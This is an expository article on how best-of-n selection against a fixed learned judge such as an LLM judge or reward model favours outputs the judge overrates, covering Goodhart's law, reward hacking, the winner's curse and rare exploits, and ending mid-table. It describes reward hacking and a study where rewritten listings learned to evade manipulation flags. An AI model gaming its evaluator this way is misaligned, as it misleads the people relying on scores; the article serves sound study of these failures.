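# Selection Pressure from Many Cheap Generators Against a Fixed Learned Judge

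## Generators, judges and selection

Selection pressure against a learned judge is the tendency of a filtering process to favour outputs that its evaluator overrates. It arises when someone can easily produce many candidates and uses a model that has learned to tell good from bad to choose among them. Many of the candidates the model prefers may really be better, but some score well only because the model is wrong about them, and these can fill the list of winners when only a small fraction is selected. This can happen without anyone intending it or training the generators to deceive.

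Economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have described related problems under several names, the best known being Goodhart's law and reward hacking. Language models have made these problems more pressing, since one model can now write thousands of texts and another can grade them all cheaply.

### A shop and its product descriptions

Suppose a shop sells a hundred products and wants a good description of each. It has a language model write a hundred descriptions per product. It then prompts a second language model to score every description and publishes the highest-scoring one for each product.

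A *generator* is anything that produces candidate outputs. Here it is the model that writes, but it could also be a program that varies earlier outputs, a spammer or a person who makes videos for a feed. The *judge* is the learned evaluator that scores or filters candidates, which here is the model that grades. A language model prompted to do this job is an *LLM judge*. The judge's number or verdict is the *score*. *True quality* is what the shop wants, which is accurate text that helps people buy the right thing. The score stands in for true quality because measuring true quality usually takes a more expensive or independent test.

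The shop uses *best-of-n*, which draws *n* candidates from a generator and keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a five-line algorithm that never changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Selection therefore leaves the shop's generator unchanged and affects only which descriptions customers see. If the shop switched off the judge and published descriptions at random, their quality would be the same as if it had never used one.

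Amazon describes a similar system, in which one language model edits product titles to emphasize the features a given shopper cares about, and an "evaluator LLM" flags results that are too generic or leave out key features. *Catalog AI*, a course notebook that builds a toy version of Amazon's system for improving catalogue text, reports that most of the text Amazon's system generated was unreliable at first and that only a small fraction improved sales. Amazon filtered out the worst text automatically, then ran experiments on shoppers to measure true quality.

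### Where score and quality part

An *exploit* is a kind of output that the judge scores far above its true quality. For example, the shop's judge might give high marks to any description that mentions an award, and the generator might occasionally invent one. The *base rate* of this exploit is the probability that one ordinary draw from the generator contains an invented award.

A judge's errors matter only when they change how it ranks outputs, so many are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest example, a judge that adds the same constant to every score and so scores every output wrongly but still ranks them all correctly. The paper also works through a generator with five possible outputs, and its numbers fit the shop example reasonably well if output *e* is the description with the invented award.

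| Output | Probability of one draw | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

This judge is roughly right about the common outputs and badly wrong about the two rare ones. Best-of-n then gives these averages for the published output:

| n | Average score | Average true quality |
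|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight draws, true quality more than doubles, because the winner is usually *c*. At a hundred draws, the number the shop uses, the published description is on average slightly worse than one picked blindly, although its score is close to the maximum. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the name *overoptimization* to the stage at which more pressure raises the score but lowers true quality. In this example, it begins after the eighth draw.

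Wahi chose the numbers to produce that curve, and other judges produce other curves. Khalaf and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how selection shifts the outputs, that as selection gets stronger, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The possibilities include steady improvement, steady decline, and a fall followed by a recovery.

Experiments with robots show that a judge's errors can cancel the benefit of sampling more candidates on one task, yet still leave a gain on average across many. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, took a fixed robot-control model, sampled up to 75 short sequences of movements at each step, and had a simulator pick the one to carry out. They deliberately added errors to the simulator. In a task of placing a frying pan, with noise of about ten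 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the predicted reward of the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196. An accurate simulator scored those same actions at 0.004 with 5 candidates and −0.001 with 75. The robot hardly ever finished the task, whereas selection with the accurate simulator brought safe completion to 100%. Khattar and colleagues picked this task out because the effect was strong there. Across all 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 still raised average safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators. With the accurate one it reached 49.8%, so the faults removed about half of the gain.

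### Cheap, fixed and learned

Low prices make a large *n* affordable. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, puts the price of having an LLM judge compare two web-page designs at about two cents, against $1.25 for sending a simulated shopper through a real browser. The shop's 10,000 gradings would therefore cost $200. Dooskin, whose company Squoosh sells such predictions, checked the judge against 330 real A/B tests, in which a site shows different visitors different versions of a page. The judge's agreement with the winning version was 0.141 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low score reflects the difficulty of the task as much as the quality of the judge, since fifteen human experts did no better than chance. Still, a shop that treated the judge's scores as sales forecasts would be selecting mostly for something other than sales.

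A judge is *fixed* if it does not change during selection, so the same fault can be exploited repeatedly. If an invented award wins for a kettle, it will also win for a toaster, and it will still work next month. Consistency can make a faulty judge look sound. Dooskin compared two independent runs of a panel of LLM votes and found that the panel's unanimous calls matched on all 31 tests the runs had in common. Agreement with the real winners in the same held-out trial was slightly below chance, though on only 33 calls. If the shop revised its judge every night, an exploit might earn only a day's sales, though each revision could introduce a new fault.

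Because the judge is learned, nobody has a list of its faults. A shop that filtered by a written rule, such as a limit of eighty words, could find the loopholes by reading the rule. A learned judge relies on regularities it picked up from examples, and some of those regularities hold only within the range the examples covered. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the judge may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports another fault. When language models chose between products described by people and by language models, they consistently favoured the machine-written descriptions. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the shop added a few human-written descriptions to its pool, a judge with this bias would tend to pass over them whatever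 their merits. Khattar and colleagues could say exactly where their simulator was wrong because they had broken it themselves, but the shop mostly finds a fault by coming across an output that benefits from it.

### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and reinforcement learning

*Goodhart's law* is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that this wording lumps together. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a noisy score also selects for the noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds,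 as with the very long answers. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure itself, as when the shop notices that good products often have awards and orders every description to mention one. In adversarial Goodhart, somebody with different goals exploits the measure.

Goodhart's law also doesn't specify how much damage optimization does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, roughly on how often the judge is wrong by a very large amount. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) builds on their definitions and adds a case with no Goodhart effect, where the measure stays informative and the true goal reaches its maximum.

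*Reward hacking* is a narrower term for gaining score by exploiting the judge's errors without doing the task better. True quality need not fall. Wahi reports an example from a production system where an LLM judge checked the reasons another model gave for its findings. After a prompt change made that model use the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of reasons that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

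The word "reward" comes from *reinforcement learning* (RL), training that changes a model's weights so that highly scored outputs become more likely. The model produces an output, a judge scores it, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights, many thousands of times over. For language models the judge is often a *reward model*, a network trained on human or simulated preferences to score outputs. Usually people mark the better of two answers, and the network learns to predict their choices. Because these labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's scores as true quality and trained smaller models to imitate it, so they could measure true quality as often as they liked.

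A reward model can be the judge in either best-of-n or RL, but only RL changes the generator. If the shop had used RL against its judge, the generator might have kept inventing awards after the judge was switched off.

To compare how far different methods move a generator's outputs, researchers use *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each outcome one takes the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

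KL = Σ (new probability) × ln(new probability / old probability)

The unit is the nat. Suppose the generator invents an award in 1% of descriptions, and after selection half of the published ones contain an invented award. Then

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 1.96 − 0.34 = 1.61 nats.

The KL divergence between a model's output distributions before and after optimization is zero if the two are identical. For best-of-n, it has an upper bound that depends only on the number of draws. In RL, developers often keep the model near its starting point by reducing the reward in proportion to the KL divergence.

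However, how far the output distribution shifts does not reliably predict harm. Wahi imagines three equally likely outputs, one of which the judge overrates. A shift of 0.280 nats can cut the overrated output's share from 33% to 15%, while a shift of 0.013 nats in another direction raises it to 40%.

### One round, many rounds, and generators that watch

The shop as described runs a single round. Its generator has no information about the judge, so the judge can select an exploit only if one turns up by chance among the hundred samples for a product.

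In *repeated selection*, the shop takes its hundred winners, has a program write variations on each, scores those, and continues for twenty rounds. Invented awards were rare in the first round, but when a text containing one wins, most of its variations will include the award, and a variation that adds a second can win the next round. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this evolutionary selection as an important special case, in which the winners of one generation determine which candidates are likely in the next. The generator still needs no information about what the judge scores highly.

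A *strategic generator* observes the judge's verdicts and changes its outputs to win. If the shop accepts descriptions from outside sellers who can see where their products rank, those sellers can do this. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation with shopping requests, each paired with ten Amazon listings for a language model to rank. A second model rewrote one listing according to a prompt, and a third revised that prompt after every batch of examples, based on how far the rewritten products had moved in the ranking. Across fifteen starting prompts and five ranking models, this feedback improved the average rank in 63 of the 75 combinations.

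Bagga and colleagues then asked whether the gains came from better descriptions or from manipulation. They told the ranking models to flag manipulative listings and rank them lower, and let the prompt-reviser try to evade this instruction. One prompt initially filled listings with extreme superlatives, and every ranking model flagged all of them. After six rounds of feedback, the models flagged fewer than 8%. The reviser was never given verdicts from GPT-5, one of the ranking models. Even so, the average change in rank under GPT-5 went from a loss of 4.14 places to a gain of 0.52. The revised prompts called for sober, factual prose, and they conclude that under this defence the gains reflect real improvement in content.

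That may well be right, but the same models produced both the ranking and the flags, so a trick they failed to recognise would have looked like an improvement. Three volunteers did rate 100 rewrites from a prompt that had started out harmless, and put the rewrites' faithfulness to the original listings at 91 out of 100, but nobody measured whether shoppers were better off.

Before trusting its judge, the shop would want to know how common an exploit must be, and how many draws it takes, for selection alone to find it. It would also want to know whether RL against the same judge goes wrong sooner or in other ways, and which defences have worked. Operators of spam filters faced this last question, against strategic generators, long before anyone used a language model as a judge.

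## Why the top score overstates quality

Even a judge with no exploits will overstate the quality of the outputs it picks. Suppose the shop's judge makes only ordinary errors, scoring some descriptions a little too high and others a little too low, regardless of quality. A description scored too high is more likely to win, so the winners' scores tend to be too high.

### Ordinary error

Write each candidate's score as

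score = quality + error

If quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero, then their sum, the score, is also normal. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures spread. The variances of independent quantities add, so the score's variance is Var(quality) + Var(error).

The highest of *n* draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 averages about 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Call this number *m*. Scaling it to the spread of the scores gives

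average top score = m × √(Var(quality) + Var(error))

Only part of that is quality. When two independent normal quantities add up to a known total, each contributes on average in proportion to its variance. Quality's share of the top score is therefore

share = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

and the winner's average quality is this share times the average top score. If both variances are 1, the share is one half:

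| n | Average top score | Winner's average quality | Winner's average quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With a thousand draws, the winner scores about 4.6, twice its actual quality of about 2.3. That quality is still higher than about 99% of what the generator writes. With a much worse judge, whose error variance is 9, the winner would score about 10.2 on average but have a quality of only about 1.0. Even then, choosing the top score would give better results than choosing at random, and more draws would improve them further.

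So this effect alone cannot make outcomes worse. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula and show that it also holds approximately when the errors are small and bounded. They point out that the formula implies true quality must rise whenever the score does. In their experiments true quality eventually fell, so another effect must have been involved.

The arithmetic is the same even if the judge gives a description the same wrong score every time, provided the errors differ between descriptions and are unrelated to quality. However, grading each description five times and averaging the scores reduces only the errors that vary from one grading to the next.

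### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

The idea comes from the oil business. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, wrote about companies bidding for drilling leases without knowing how much oil is in the ground. The economist Richard Thaler (1988) credits them with the first discussion of what is now called the *winner's curse*. The highest bidder tends to be a company that has overestimated the tract's value. Even if a company's estimates are right on average across all the tracts it bids on, they will tend to be too high for the ones it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) examined this hypothesis with a mathematical model and found that it held much more generally. Thaler suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will very probably be well below the jar's value and the winning bid above it.

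The shop differs from an auction in that one judge values many objects, rather than many judges valuing one. Smith and Winkler (2006) study this kind of problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*, where a decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, all of it error. With thirty such options, it would average about 2.

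The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for this case after a reader found an error. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally published, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, these figures are 0.21 and 92%.

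Something similar happens on public leaderboards for language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the gap was unremarkable, but a company allowed to withdraw the lower copy would have gained 17 points without improving the model. In early 2025 Meta had 27 private variants on the leaderboard, and the rules allowed it to publish only the one it preferred. The judges were human voters, but the selection was best-of-n. In self-improvement loops, the same overstatement can recur every time a winner's score is used to choose what to build on next.

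The standard remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that combines each estimate with prior knowledge of how much the options vary. If quality and error are normally distributed, this means multiplying the score by the share of the scores' variance that comes from quality, which reduces the shop's 4.6 to 2.3. An article published a year after Smith and Winkler's used the same kind of analysis, as one of its authors recalls in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

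If the judge is equally reliable about every candidate, this correction doesn't change the ranking. The shop publishes the same description but expects less of it. The winner can change when reliability differs between candidates. For example, with a quality variance of 1, a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 4 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 1.

### Errors with heavier tails

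All this depends on how often very large errors occur. As errors get larger, their probability falls extremely fast in a normal distribution but more slowly than any exponential curve in a *heavy-tailed* one, where a huge error is always plausible.

Suppose quality is normal with variance 1, as before, but the probability of an error above *x* is 1/x³ for any *x* above 1. An output could score 10 by combining a quality of 5 with an error of 5. A quality above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million draws and an error above 5 once in 125, so both occur together about once in 440 million. An error above 10 occurs once in a thousand draws, so nearly every output with a score that high has ordinary quality and a very large error.

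Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what follows when one keeps only outputs that score above a threshold *t* and then raises the threshold. Best-of-n with a large *n* works in much the same way, since the winner comes from far up the range of scores. They assume that

- quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite average;
- error is *subexponential*, which means that the probability that two independent errors add up to more than *x*, divided by the probability that a single one exceeds *x*, approaches 2 as *x* grows;
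- quality has a much lighter tail than error: for some *p* above 1, t^p × P(quality > t) / P(error > t) approaches zero.

Under these conditions, as *t* goes to infinity,

average quality of outputs scoring above t → average quality of all outputs

Extreme selection then yields no gain in quality, although milder selection may have helped. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that the average quality of the survivors grows without limit as selection tightens if quality has no upper limit and the error's tail is light enough that P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) approaches zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors. They have parallel results for RL with a KL penalty, where heavy-tailed error lets some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence from the original model and no more quality than it has.

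The "catastrophic" outcome is only a return to the average quality of a random pick. If the judge's error is independent of quality, selecting for a high score cannot do worse on average than picking at random, whatever the error's distribution. For any given error, a better output is at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one, so the outputs that clear it cannot be worse than average. In the first section's table of five outputs, however, quality fell from 0.31 with one draw to 0.10 with 4,096, because that judge's errors depended on quality and its largest error was on one of the worst outputs.

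### Are real errors heavy-tailed or independent?

To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues looked at the distribution of scores from two of them. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 short texts written by a language model, and the scores looked roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) were harder to classify, but still consistent with a light tail. The highest-scoring token sequence they could find scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and the language model had practically no chance of writing it. The results suggest that heavy tails are not the usual problem with reward models. The evidence is indirect, though, because they measured scores and not errors, and a better search might have found worse cases.

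Best-of-n isn't always safe, though it would be if the judge's errors were both light-tailed and independent. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small language model answered school mathematics problems and a reward model chose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by n = 512. If the reward model's errors had been independent and normal, a higher score would always have been a better sign that the answer was right.

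Kwa and colleagues think independence is the assumption that fails. They suggest that very high scores may come from features of the text that are themselves undesirable. They say the decline that Gao and colleagues found could also have happened because OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the public models they tested themselves.

Independence is also hard to relax safely. A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that selection can fail even when the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Quality is normal with variance 1. The judge adds a normal error with variance 4 to ordinary outputs, those with quality between −1 and 1, and scores all others perfectly. Only about one draw in a billion has a true quality above 6, but roughly one in a thousand is an ordinary output that scores above 6 by error, so nearly all the outputs with such scores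 are ordinary. Kwa and colleagues say the winners' average quality approaches 0 as the score rises. It actually approaches 1, because better ordinary outputs need less error to reach a given score, and at extreme scores this difference leaves almost only those with quality near 1. The counterexample still works because average quality levels off however high the score goes.

Later work has looked for results that rest on weaker assumptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how the correlation between the measure and the goal changes as optimization of the measure intensifies, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption of independence. Neither paper describes the errors of the shop's own judge.

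### Which Goodhart effects selection can produce

The winner's curse is regressional Goodhart, the first of the four kinds of Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. Each kind arises under different conditions.

| Effect | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection on a noisy measure |
| Extremal | Selection strong enough to reach extreme values |
| Causal | An intervention on the measure or on something that influences it |
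| Adversarial | Another agent with other goals |

Selection alone can therefore produce the regressional and extremal effects. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal effect into two types. In the first, the judge has learned a simplified rule that is nearly right within its training range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In the second, the world or the instrument behaves differently past some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for.

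Best-of-n only chooses among finished outputs, so it cannot produce a causal effect. An adversarial effect needs a strategic generator. Repeated selection among variations made by a blind program still produces only the effects in the first two rows of the table, although it can reach extreme values that a single round would almost never sample.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of their environment, calls the regressional effect the easiest to overcome because Bayesian reasoning handles it. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases. The shop could estimate ordinary error by having people grade a few hundred typical descriptions, but those grades would reveal little about the strange descriptions that win when *n* is very large.

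### The evidence from reused test sets

Machine learning researchers have long scored thousands of models on the same test set, published the best and built on them. This practice resembles selection against a fixed judge, and it has held up well. If selection exploits a judge's errors, the winning models should have become fitted to the test set's particular examples, and their scores should overstate how well they do on new ones.

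In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether models had improved by exploiting the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to roughly 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If the gains had come from exploiting the old test, they should have shrunk on the new one.

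Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They made three new versions of the ImageNet test, all with correct labels, and average accuracy varied by 14 points depending on how readily human annotators had matched the images to their labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication matched its images to the originals. Correcting for it left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. Recht and colleagues had acknowledged that reuse of the original test might still have contributed about equally to every model's drop, which their method could not detect.

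In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants see their scores on a public part of the test set during the competition, and a hidden part decides the final ranking. The busiest competition they examined in detail had 35,247 submissions. Public and hidden scores mostly agreed, and where the top submissions did look overfitted, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The clear exceptions had other problems, such as a public test set of only 90 examples or a split that wasn't random. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of the site, also finds that the two scores generally move together, with large gaps in some competitions.

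These results count against the idea that heavy selection on a fixed measure always ruins it. The size of the errors helps explain the difference. The number of attempts does not, since Kaggle's busiest competition had more submissions than the shop has descriptions. A model's test score is an average over many examples, so most of the luck cancels out. Suppose 1,000 equally good models each get half the questions right on average, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test of 10,000 questions, the standard deviation of a score is half a percentage point, and luck lifts the best score by about 1.6 points. On a test of 100 questions, luck lifts it by about 16 points.

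Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, but some important tests are far smaller. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

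The contestants also had less room to exploit a test than a text generator has to exploit a judge. Recht and colleagues point out that researchers train their models in similar ways on the same data, so few of the models that reach the test are much better on it than they are in general. They also cite *The Ladder* (2015), which proposes giving contestants less feedback to limit how far repeated submissions can inflate leaderboard scores. Recht and colleagues think researchers may unintentionally follow a similar discipline.

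The most important difference is that the Kaggle comparison cannot detect a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing. Both parts of a Kaggle test use the same scoring rule and the same kind of labels, so a gap between them shows only that contestants have exploited the luck of one particular sample. The equivalent check for the shop would be to have the same judge grade its winning style of description on a hundred new products. Descriptions that claim an invented award would pass, because the judge would overrate them there too, and a fault that appears once in a million drafts might not appear in either batch.

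## How selection finds rare faults in a judge

A fault that affects one draft in a million will usually escape a test, but it can still decide the result if the pool of candidates is large enough. The argument has five steps:

1. The judge scores some kind of output far above its true quality.
2. The generator sometimes produces that kind of output.
3. The pool is large enough to contain one.
4. It outscores the best honest candidate, meaning the best one whose score owes nothing to the exploit.
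5. So it wins.

The conclusion follows if the other four statements are true, but each of them can be false.

### Errors that change no choice

Overscoring is harmless if it leaves the ranking unchanged, as when the judge adds the same constant to every score. The constant can differ between products. If the shop's judge scores every kettle description too high by one fixed amount and every toaster description too low by another, it can still pick the right description for each product, because kettle descriptions compete only with one another. The constant would matter if the shop published every description that scored above 0.8, since an extra 0.1 would let in descriptions that deserve 0.75.

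A judge can also be fairly accurate overall and still choose badly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge whose scores had a 0.47 correlation with true quality. Picking the highest-scored answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random selection.

Best-of-n can only return text that the generator wrote. Wahi points out that this rarely makes an exploit impossible, because a language model normally gives every possible text some positive probability. But many texts, like the high-scoring token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found, are too improbable to appear in practice.

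### How large the pool must be

An exploit with base rate *p* is absent from a single draw with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, it is absent from all *n* with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one exploit in the pool) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Base rate | 100 draws | 10,000 draws | 10 million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
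| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 99.995% |

A validation test of 10,000 ordinary drafts has about a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million exploit, and the grader would still have to recognise it. A pool of ten million drafts would contain about ten such exploits. The judge's average accuracy won't reveal the fault, because an error on one output in a million barely changes it. Wahi warns that a class of mistakes can dominate what an optimizer selects even when it is too rare to dominate a calibration metric.

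A clean test also doesn't rule out rare exploits. An exploit that occurs in 3 of every 10,000 drafts has a 5% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000, but ten million drafts would contain about 3,000 instances of it. Grading a few hundred winners from pools of the size the shop intends to use would reveal more, because selection concentrates the drafts that the judge overrates.

The harm an exploit can do also depends on how the drafts are grouped. The shop writes 10,000 drafts, but the judge chooses among only 100 at a time, once for each of 100 products. A one-in-a-million exploit has about a 1% chance of getting onto the shop's site at all, and it would probably spoil only one product's page. If the judge instead chose the shop's slogan from ten million drafts, the same exploit could become the slogan.

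The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every draw, but rates usually differ between prompts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measures the effect of such differences for correct answers rather than exploits. The model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. Using each problem's own rate gave only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Invented awards may likewise be common in descriptions of wine and almost absent from descriptions of light bulbs.

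In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this unevenness to predict failures too rare to have appeared in a test. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability of a particular bad output, such as instructions for making chlorine gas, even when that probability was very small. They took the ten highest probabilities, transformed them so that they should fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extended the line to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

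That would be a useful warning, but the method can only measure a behaviour that someone has thought to specify. Once the shop suspected invented awards, it could use the method to estimate how often they would appear.

### Rivals and ties

An exploit that turns up still has to win. Let *u* be the probability that one draw scores higher than the exploit. The exploit wins if no draw beats it and at least one draw is the exploit, so in the absence of ties

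P(exploit wins) = (1 − u)^n − (1 − u − p)^n

This is an instance of the best-of-n formula that *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives for any output. If nothing outscores the exploit, *u* is zero and the formula reduces to the chance that the exploit appears.

Larger pools also contain better honest drafts, which can keep a mild exploit from ever winning often. Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution, and an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 drafts always scores three standard deviations above the honest average. Thirteen or fourteen honest drafts in 10,000 score higher than that. The exploit's chance of winning peaks at just under 3% in a pool of around 700 drafts, and falls to less than one in a million in a pool of 10,000. An exploit generally can't win often at any pool size unless it is more common than the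 honest drafts that outscore it.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) points out that if the number of good answers in a pool stays fixed, adding more candidates can only raise the chance of accepting a bad one. Extra candidates normally include some good answers, but on a hard prompt there may be very few to compete with the bad ones.

Many judges score on a coarse scale, so exploits can tie with honest candidates. If the shop's judge marks out of ten, a draft with an invented award can't beat an honest draft that gets a ten. Suppose one draft in 100 is honest and gets a ten, while one in 10,000 is an exploit that also gets a ten. If the shop breaks ties at random, an exploit wins about 1% of the time in a large pool, and adding more drafts doesn't change this. More generally, Iyengar proves that as *n* grows, the chance that the winner is correct approaches the proportion of correct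 outputs among those with the top score.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, about 67% of pairwise comparisons of answers were ties. But a score ceiling offers little protection if honest drafts seldom reach it, and it also prevents the judge from telling a good description from an excellent one.

### The limit on how far selection can reach

An output with base rate *p* can win only if at least one of the *n* draws produces it. The chance of that is at most *np*, the sum of the chances for each draw. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of any output or kind of output by at most *n*. With 100 drafts per product, an exploit found in one draft in a million can appear in at most one published description in 10,000 on average. For an exploit found in one draft in a hundred, the limit is 100% and gives no protection.

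This also limits the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's ordinary ones. No output's new probability can exceed *n* times its old one, so the divergence cannot exceed ln n. Beirami and colleagues prove a tighter bound:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The right-hand side comes from a calculation with ranks. Give each draw a percentile *t* between 0 and 1 according to its score, so that ordinary draws are spread evenly. The highest of *n* percentiles then has the density n × t^(n−1), compared with 1 for an ordinary draw. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives

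ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln t) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because the average of ln t among winners is −1/n. The result is 1.40 nats for 10 draws, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000.

Researchers had commonly treated this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound, and that it can be far too high when the generator often repeats the same output. Their simplest example is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most raise the probability of the higher-scoring output from one half to one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* becomes.

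A small divergence does not make selection safe. Suppose selection makes a one-in-a-million exploit appear in 1% of published outputs and leaves the relative frequencies of all the others unchanged. Then

KL = 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

The exploit has become 10,000 times more common, but the divergence is only 0.08 nats because 99% of the outputs have hardly changed. A divergence this small is not reassuring if a single bad output could do serious damage.

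The divergence can also level off and then rise again. Beirami and colleagues plot an example with five outputs. The highest-scoring output has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence settles at about 1.4 nats while the second-best output wins almost every time, then rises steeply as *n* approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to win. Measurements that stop at a few hundred draws would miss almost all of that rise.

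### Five outputs and two faulty judges

Wahi's five-output example shows how much it matters which outputs a judge overrates. Judge A, from the earlier table, overrates the rare outputs *d* and *e*. Judge B gives 0.90 to *a*, the worthless output that makes up half of all drafts. It scores *c* slightly too low, at 0.85, and scores the other three correctly.

To find each output's chance of winning, put the outputs in order of score, add up the base probabilities as far as that output, and raise the total to the power *n*. This gives the probability that every draw scores that much or less. Subtracting the figure for the output just below leaves the chance that this output is the winner. Under judge A with ten draws:

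| Output | Draws scoring this much or less | To the 10th power | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
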